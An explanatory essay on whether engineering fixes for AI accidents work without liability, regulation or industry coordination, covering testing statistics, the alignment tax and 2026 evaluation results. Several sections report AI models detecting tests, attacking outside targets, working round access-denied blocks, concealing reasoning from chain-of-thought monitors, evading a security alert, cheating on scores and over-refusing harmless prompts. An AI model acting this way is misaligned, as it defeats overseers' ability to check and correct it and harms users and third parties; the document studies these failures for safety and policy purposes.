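# Whether technical remedies for AI accidents work without liability, regulation and coordination

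## AI accidents, their usual remedy and the argument that it is not enough

An AI accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits a cyclist. The obvious remedy for engineers is to build the system better and test it more thoroughly before release, and the research field of AI safety has grown largely around that remedy.

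Some people who study AI policy think technical remedies are not enough to prevent AI accidents. The companies that build AI compete with one another, and precautions take time and money, so a company that knows how to make its system safer may still decide not to. If so, some accidents happen because companies have too little reason to use safety methods that already exist. Preventing those accidents would take law or agreement as well as engineering. The argument rests on several disputable premises, and its proponents differ widely in how strongly they state the conclusion.

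### Three categories of risk and their usual remedies

Writers on AI risk long used two categories, accident and misuse. Misuse is harm that a user causes on purpose, as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack a power station. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, which arises from incentives and the environment rather than from one person's intent or one system's fault. Their plainest example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one much-debated reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped to bring on the war by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, even though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them.

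People usually pair each category with its own kind of remedy: engineering for accidents, restricted access for misuse, and institutions for structural risk. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) build this pairing into their definitions by grouping risks according to what would reduce them. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches skilled people across most mental work. To prevent misuse, they propose blocking access to dangerous capabilities by vetting users, monitoring requests and guarding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They write that structural risks often need "new norms or institutions", which a developer can hardly supply, and they leave these risks out of scope.

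The paper covers accidents under two of its headings, mistakes and misalignment. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Examples include an AI that took a sarcastic post for serious advice and recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, and an AI running a power grid that overloads a line it does not know needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm that the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, with "knowingly" defined broadly enough to include any bias learned in training. One model the paper cites, when asked to comment on an argument, agreed with the user's stated opinion of it 80% of the time. The paper proposes technical remedies for both. For mistakes, it recommends more capable systems, staged release, "shields" that check an action before the system carries it out, and keeping AI away from situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment,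 it recommends better oversight during training, plus monitoring and access controls around the model in case the training fails.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy. It covers competition between developers in a separate chapter on risk management, as a reason why every kind of risk is hard to control. That placement suits the argument here better than a separate category for structural risk, because the argument is that competition makes ordinary malfunctions more likely.

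Writers usually, but not always, pair AI accidents with technical remedies. A table in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists customer checks and stronger security against intentional harm, but better accountability and the analysis of past failures against unintentional harm. These last two measures concern organisations at least as much as software. Other writers dispute the categories.

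### The last step in the causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the older division of AI risks into misuse and accidents draws attention only to "the last step in a causal chain", either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. People then ask what would have happened if the culprit had lacked the motive or the access, or if the engineer had been more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations, changing any one person would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

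They apply this in two directions. The first is the effect of AI on its surroundings. If AI made missiles and submarines much easier to track, a nuclear state might fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate early in a crisis. This could lead to war even if no AI system malfunctioned. The second is the effect of the surroundings on AI, where the harm can look like a simple technical failure. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, before which engineers under career and market pressure had switched off the emergency brake. They conclude that technical investments and changes "are not sufficient by themselves", because somebody also has to change the pressures. Only this second claim matters for accidents, and a reader who finds the nuclear scenario far-fetched can still accept it.

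This idea has a longer history in the study of industrial disasters. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) connects it to Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of "normal accidents" and to later work on AI that traces failures in complex, tightly coupled systems to organisational decisions more often than to isolated technical faults. Perrow's theory focuses on complexity, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasise incentives and so propose changing them.

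Within a country, they say, legislatures, agencies and courts usually make that change by writing regulation and deciding who is liable for what. They see regulators' lack of resources and competence as the main obstacle. Between countries, no authority can do this. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an operational advantage from the speed. Policymakers like Work know that such weapons carry a high risk of accidents, but may build them anyway.

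### Technical, institutional and competitive remedies

Three kinds of remedy come up throughout the debate. A technical remedy, such as reliability research, safety training or testing, changes the system or what people know about it. An institutional remedy is a rule or body that changes what a developer must do or pay for, such as regulation, audits, insurance or liability (the law that makes whoever caused a harm pay damages). A competitive remedy, such as a shared standard, changes how developers compete so that none gains by cutting precautions.

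Developing a test that detects whether a model will delete a user's files without permission is a technical remedy. A statute requiring every developer to run the test is an institutional remedy, and an agreement among developers to run it before each release is a competitive one. These categories overlap, because a statute that binds all developers also removes the competitive advantage of skipping the test.

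In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) distinguish agreements on safety from the cartels they can resemble. Companies can agree to stop competing over how little they spend on safety and still compete over everything else. Antitrust law protects some rivalry that is bad for firms but good for the public, such as a price war, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that a contest to cut safety spending is different if it leaves both worse off. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading AI companies coordinate and collaborate on safety research so that none of them gets dragged into a "race to the bottom".

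### The argument in six premises

Written out, the argument runs like this.

1. Methods that lower the risk of accidents exist, or researchers can find them.
2. Using those methods costs the developer something.
3. Customers do not pay for enough of them.
4. Rivals therefore skip precautions.
5. Better methods do not by themselves remove the pressure to skip.
6. Liability, regulation or coordination can remove it, or at least weaken it.

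The conclusion is that reducing accident risk takes more than technical remedies.

Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering practices, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as they have against human ones. They are less sure about misalignment, which they call an open problem.

Askell and colleagues already state most of the next three premises. They say that careful development requires money for curating data, testing and research. It can also reduce performance, as when a company caps the speed of its self-driving cars, and it means forgoing revenue from products the company declines to build. Above all, it takes time. Delay hurts most when being first brings a large reward. They concede that being first often brings no such reward, since later entrants can learn from the first one's mistakes, and they present their paper as an analysis of "more pessimistic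 scenarios" in which being first carries at least a moderate advantage.

Askell and colleagues start from the economist's usual presumption that markets reward safety. Buyers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for it, and a company that sells dangerous products loses its reputation. This incentive is weaker when buyers cannot judge the product, and few can judge a neural network. It also fails when the harm falls on somebody else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Economists call the harm to pedestrians an externality because it falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it, and they expect companies to spend too little on avoiding it.

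Rivalry makes matters worse. Suppose several companies are racing to build the same kind of system and one cuts back on testing to go faster. Its expected place in the race improves and the others' places drop, so they have a reason to cut back too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if none had, but every system is more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure in today's industry, where a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant gave the opinion, without describing a particular release, that firms will release models even when they privately think outsized harm is probable, and cited the car and chemical industries as precedents.

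The third and fourth premises describe separate shortfalls in safety investment. According to Askell and colleagues, a company certain of being first would invest in safety only as much as customers, courts and regulators reward, which may already be too little. A company with close rivals invests even less.

Without the fifth premise, the natural response to the other four would be to fund more research until safety requires almost no sacrifice. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose that a breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems, though not all, with a fairly small loss of performance, and that everyone learns of it. Will the systems that people build be safer? The AI researcher David Krueger gave one reason for doubt in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody wants to deploy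 a badly aligned system, since it does nothing useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and developers are tempted to deploy it in between. He calls this the "ditch of danger". He gives the example of a developer who stands to make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, and the developer bears almost none of that harm.

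For the sixth premise, Askell and colleagues point to industries like pharmaceuticals, where speed to market is also very valuable but firms do not compete by selling untested drugs. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made safety failures expensive, and so raised the "bottom" of any race to the bottom to a level that regulators and consumers accept. They add that clumsy regulation can increase risk, and that AI companies can move abroad to escape regulation.

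The argument fails in a different way depending on which premise is false. If precautions cost nothing, developers have no reason to skip them. If customers pay for enough safety, the market provides the incentive that the argument expects from law. If better methods remove the pressure, research is a remedy for bad incentives as well as for bad software. If the sixth premise is false, the argument may still identify the problem correctly, but it has no remedy to recommend.

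The fourth premise is also a matter of degree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competition becomes a collective-action problem only "under some conditions", and that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can each change the outcome. The last of these supports the opposing view, since a developer may find that reliability helps sell its systems.

### A strong reading and a weak one

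Read strongly, "not sufficient" means that technical work achieves nothing alone. The weaker reading is that it would achieve more with the help of institutions or agreements.

Most of the writers above accept the weak reading. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers at Uber "might have helped". Shah and colleagues, who include Dafoe and work for an AI developer, call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues include safety research in what responsible companies should fund. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about the model described on GovAI's page, cautiously says that technical safety research alone "may not be enough". Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems are on the whole becoming more reliable and secure, but that the impact of technical safeguards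 still depends on the governance around them.

The strong reading is harder to attribute to anyone. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology comes closest. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators, procedures and surroundings, so nobody can establish it by working on the model alone. A highly accurate face-recognition system can do grave harm if misused, while an unreliable weather forecast need not endanger an aircraft whose pilots know how to react when the weather changes. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, quotes him and dismisses model-centred methods as a "safety veneer". But even Dobbe grants that technical methods may make a model more reliable, though he denies that reliability entitles anyone to call the model safe. His reasons also have little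 to do with competitive pressure, which he mentions mainly as a cause of hasty software patches. One could accept his whole case and still reject the second, third and fourth premises.

The AI researcher Critch (2024) takes a position close to Dobbe's but makes a different claim. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, he tells researchers who want to help humanity that no technical field, including AI safety, is certain to do so regardless of how people apply its results. This leaves open how much good the work does on average.

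The post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* goes further than the strong reading and suggests that safety work may do net harm ("p(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It argues that cautious companies spend money on safety and turn down lucrative contracts, so investors drift towards reckless competitors, which end up with more of the industry.

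One clear case in which better engineering reduced accidents without a new law or agreement would refute the strong reading. Even many such cases would not refute the weak reading, because it is about precautions that developers knew about but did not take.

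## What reliability research and testing achieve when they are fully used

The argument's first premise is that methods for lowering accident risk exist, or that researchers can find them. To judge this premise separately from the other five, we can consider a developer with no rivals, no deadline and a sincere wish to release a safe system. That developer can achieve a good deal, but it also faces limits that have nothing to do with incentives, and a law that only required more testing would not remove them.

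### How a developer finds and fixes a fault

Suppose the developer sells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and worries that the agent will buy things its user never approved. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will work, and evidence from those conditions. The developer first has to decide what counts as a failure, including whether the agent fails if it puts the wrong item in the basket but stops before paying. The developer also has to decide whether the agent must cope with a web page on which a scammer has planted instructions.

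The developer then evaluates the agent by running it through a fixed set of shopping tasks and counting the unapproved purchases. Red-teamers, who may be people or other AI models, look for failures that the fixed set missed. The developer retrains the model to behave differently in those cases, or changes something around it, for example by making the agent ask before every payment, and then tests again. Some of the new tests repeat old ones to check that earlier fixes still work. Others use situations that were not part of the training, because a model can memorise corrections without learning the general lesson. After release, the developer monitors real use and applies what it finds in the next round of training and testing.

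Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model like repairing a machine. They add that when a developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools, evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold, so the developer has to retest whatever the change affects. Retraining a model to remove one unwanted behavior also sometimes strengthens another.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes most of this loop. An automated red-teaming agent called GPT-Red attacks the model, and OpenAI trains the model to resist the attacks. On OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in outside content, resistance rose from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. The improvement was much smaller in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which gave attackers 15 attempts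 at each scenario. It estimated that they succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol, a reduction by a factor of about 3.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the agent completes *n* shopping tasks without an unapproved purchase. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 1%, and lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. If users then asked the agent to make a million purchases a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about 100 unapproved purchases a day.

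A test of Astra by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, shows how narrowly the bound applies. OpenAI reports that Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, Astra falsified none, so the upper bound is 0.015%. Leaving out the explanation was a small change to the prompt, but Astra then falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is more than ten times the bound.

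The chance of finding an unknown fault follows a similar curve. If a fault turns up on average once in 400 hours of a tester's time, the chance of finding it within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/400). For a fault ten times rarer, the 400 becomes 4,000.

| Tester-hours | Chance of finding a fault that appears once in 400 hours | Chance of finding a fault that appears once in 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
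| 100 | 22% | 2% |
| 400 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 4,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The returns from testing diminish quickly. For the more common fault, the first 100 hours raise the chance of finding it by 22 percentage points, while the last 100 of 1,000 hours add about two. A developer that stops at 100 hours will probably miss this fault. The rarer fault will probably go undetected even after 1,000 hours of testing, and 100,000 customers who each use the product for an hour will then encounter it about 25 times in total.

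Both formulas assume that trials are independent and resemble real use, and neither assumption holds very well. Ten testers who spend 100 hours each trying the same tricks have not done 1,000 hours of independent searching. If a developer makes 30,000 trials by rewording 300 scenarios a hundred times each, and the rewording makes no difference, it has run only 300 trials and can claim a rate below 1%, not 0.01%. In real use, one failure also makes others more likely. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose one agent makes an error in 1 task out of 100, and a second agent checking its work misses 1 error out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, 1 task in 10,000 ends badly, but if the second agent tends to miss the same errors the first one makes, the figure is closer to 1 in 100.

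### Reliability and average accuracy

An agent's usual score is the share of tasks it completes, which leaves out much of what a safety engineer wants to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability from this average. Two agents can both succeed half the time, even though one always completes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task. A user can learn what to trust the first agent with. To distinguish the two, the researchers run each task repeatedly, take its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² across tasks. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.

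The researchers use eleven further measures. Some test whether an agent copes with a rephrased request or a broken tool, and others test whether its stated confidence matches its results. The researchers keep the severity of rule violations out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine on average.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, before Astra, so it provides little evidence about the newest models. It does count against the hope that reliability comes automatically as models get smarter. The finding is consistent with the first premise, which is only that reliability methods exist, but somebody has to use them deliberately.

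### Evidence from 2026 that deliberate work pays

The broadest recent demonstration is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The study covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes of computing time on it, received a score on three to five benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate check disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

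The agents never saw the questions the evaluator used to score them, and the researchers withheld one further benchmark for each fault altogether. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, Anthropic says, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the humans closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the automated figure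 is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. For the first premise, this comparison matters less than the fact that the automated methods reduced all ten faults.

These gains, however, came on models much weaker than those in commercial use. In an early trial on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. Nobody has tested whether the gains survive further heavy training on other tasks. The automated researchers also needed monitoring, since 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

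OpenAI's results concern a model that people use. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and accounts, and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for Astra. The rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero.

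Users will notice a smaller change than those figures suggest. By default, the deployed agent also receives a written policy on when to stop and ask for approval. With that policy, the failure rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. The policy alone more than halved Sol's failures. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself and made them hard on purpose, so 3.0% is not an estimate of how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work.

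Some tests that OpenAI built after training had finished help to show whether Astra learned something general or only the kinds of case it met in training. One of them confronted the models with an obstacle, such as an access-denied message, and recorded whether they looked for a way round it. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. That is good evidence of general improvement, but 19% is still a high failure rate for a model whose training covered respect for restrictions.

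All of this work starts from a fault that somebody has already described. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimise when a fault is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Anthropic reports substantial progress on the scenarios in which its models once resorted to blackmail, but still finds worrying behaviour when it explores new simulated workplaces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research whose results people cannot easily check, automated researchers could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A developer would then feel confident in a model it had failed to fix.

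### Models that recognise a test

A test measures how a model behaves during the test, and developers hope it will behave the same way in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Running more trials does not solve this, because if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, 30,000 trials without a failure show only that it behaves well in tests.

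Awareness of being evaluated probably does not explain all of Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34, but Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This check could not rule out the effect of awareness that the models did not write down. In its own tests, Apollo saw signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

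The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result when it gave Astra very hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by offering malicious code to a simulated open-source project. When AISI told it more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced its actions.

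Anthropic met the same ambiguity when it recreated one of its security incidents in simulation. Two newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than the model involved in the incident, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. A model that takes harmful actions only when it believes its environment is simulated is still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from developers other than OpenAI had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

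Outside reviewers share this worry. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Most of these figures for awareness come from reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers also use it to catch misbehaviour after release, and both uses depend on the model writing down the relevant reasoning.

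OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought has become less dependable. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. It can also control its chains of thought far better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI told the models to reason under odd constraints, such as avoiding certain words, and compared chains of similar length. Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, and still answered correctly.

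OpenAI does not know why this happened. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, which is the obvious way for a developer to cause such a problem. If that is right, the loss was a side effect of making the model more capable, and caution alone would not have prevented it.

The loss is partial. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems in secret, a monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt, though OpenAI had set it to allow many false alarms. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, but it warns that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much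 less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

### Long conversations and long tasks

Many safety tests consist of a single prompt and a single answer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), open-source models gave safe responses 85–100% of the time at the first turn, but that did not reliably predict how they behaved in long conversations under sustained pressure. Existing multi-turn tests usually stop after three to ten turns, while a Belgian case mentioned in the study involved six weeks of contact with a chatbot called Eliza.

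Danger can also build up from remarks that look harmless individually. Many evaluations nonetheless present a user's distress in one clear message, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). The study also describes an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly because they gave different weight to safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context. Running more trials will not settle this disagreement about the right answer.

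Developers can partly address the problem of long conversations by simulating users. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a November 2026 paper, recommended having one AI model play the user, letting the conversation develop, and failing the tested model if it gives a single inappropriate reply. OpenAI already tests mental-health conversations with simulated users. Long conversations are therefore the easiest of the limits discussed here to address, but the number of possible conversations grows much faster than any test budget. If a user has ten plausible things to say at each turn, ten turns allow ten billion conversations. Agents that work for days pose the same problem and are more expensive to test. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only in such work and take many long runs to observe.

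### Harm before the release test

Pre-deployment testing protects the public from harm a model might cause after release, but not from harm it causes earlier, during training, evaluation or use inside the company. The evaluation itself can lead to harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Internal use also carries a slower risk. AI companies increasingly use their models to help with research, including safety research. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* warns that a model that behaves badly in that role could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. AISI simulated such work and found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

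A willing developer can move its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra-class models must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them, and the company has isolated them more strictly and monitors everything they do. Once a model passes, its use is restricted for an initial period. These measures are also technical remedies, so the gap is in release testing, not in engineering as a whole. But a developer has to run a new model to get its first test results, and during that run safety depends on how well the developer has contained the model.

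## What safety costs the developer: the alignment tax

The argument's second premise is that precautions cost the developer something. This cost is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. markovial and Dakara define it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one, and they include developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. In principle, the tax can range from zero to total. A total tax means that the aligned system is useless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

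### From a claim about delay to a drop in test scores

The alignment tax began as a claim about development time. The reference entry *alignment tax* lists a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, titled with the claim that aligning an AGI "adds significant development time". According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, Yudkowsky came up with the idea, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularised the term.

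*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) measured the alignment tax on language models by comparing their coding scores with and without a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Small models did significantly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better, so the paper discusses "taxes/bonuses".

The best-known early measurement of the alignment tax comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it on people's judgments of its answers. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process recovered most of the loss. The final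 training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the tax on making a model helpful, which is the part of alignment that customers notice first. That tax looks negative, since the aligned model was the better product. But InstructGPT mostly did what users told it to do, even when that could cause harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

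### Performance, money and time

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, split the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay online by January 2023. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned. A development tax is what the developer spends on researchers, human raters and computing to align it. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

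A proposal can be competitive on one of the three but not on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, which makes a similar division, considers a proposal to train state-of-the-art systems to have human values. It rates the proposal as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because the training would probably be hard to get right.

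Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. He thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch to another. His rough guess for InstructGPT's total development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, well above the share for computing alone. Most of that work would have taken similar effort for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the percentage should fall as models get more expensive. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote his essay, the company could reuse enough data and code to produce a fairly good model in three.

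### What recent measurements found

In early 2025, researchers found a large performance tax in models trained to reason at length before answering. For *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. When the examples were curt refusals, the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5. When the examples included reasoning that led to a safe answer, the score fell only to 56.3, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions harmfully. The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips, so almost the entire tax was lost performance, and the loss was large enough to ruin the product.

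To Huang and colleagues, the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training simply follows reasoning training. Other researchers have since changed the procedure. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to write better safety examples and to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, go further and train for safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculate two directions in which to adjust the model's parameters, *s* to make it safer and *r* to make it reason better. If the two conflict, which means that their product *s*·*r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

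*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*

This removes only the part of the safety adjustment that would undo the reasoning adjustment. The guarantee is approximate because small losses can still build up over many steps.

The average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. Safety scores rose steeply for all three, from 44.0 to 92.8 for the 7-billion model. On these figures, the performance tax is about zero.

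However, safety training made the 7-billion-parameter model much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Its rate of wrongful refusals in three tests of overcaution rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, then fell to 22.3% after further training against needless refusals. The reasoning scores above seem to belong to the version before that further training. Sun and colleagues do not count these refusals as part of the tax, because they define it as lost reasoning ability. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines it as the usefulness a model loses on harmless requests, which is closer to what a customer would care about, and by that definition the tax is still considerable. These tests deliberately use prompts that look suspicious, so ordinary customers would meet far fewer refusals.

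The cost of monitoring has fallen faster. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that screens conversations for dangerous requests. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flags 0.05% of conversations and uses less than a twentieth of the computing.

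Monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour also adds to the developer's costs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a developer can get similar ability, and reasoning that is easier to monitor, by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax".

Some evidence suggests that safety and quality rise together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranked 32 open models by how well they resisted attempts to extract harmful answers, and the three safest were all reasoning models. This evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways, and Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training made their models less safe.

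Most of these studies measure refusals and screening, which are precautions against misuse. The performance tax may well be smaller for precautions against accidents, since customers also want an agent that does not delete the wrong files. For example, the methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found left the model's general abilities largely intact. The second premise therefore looks doubtful as a claim about performance, but much more plausible as a claim about money and time, because a developer has to spend both on testing even if the model comes out better.

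### An invented example

Suppose a developer could test a finished model for longer before release. The figures are invented. The extra testing would cost $10 million and delay the release, which would let a rival that does not test take $30 million in sales. It would also cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. Such an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $3.5 billion.

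| Expected cost of an accident | To the developer | To other people | To everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra testing (2%) | $20 million | $70 million | $90 million |
| With the extra testing (0.5%) | $5 million | $17.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Saving | $15 million | $52.5 million | $67.5 million |

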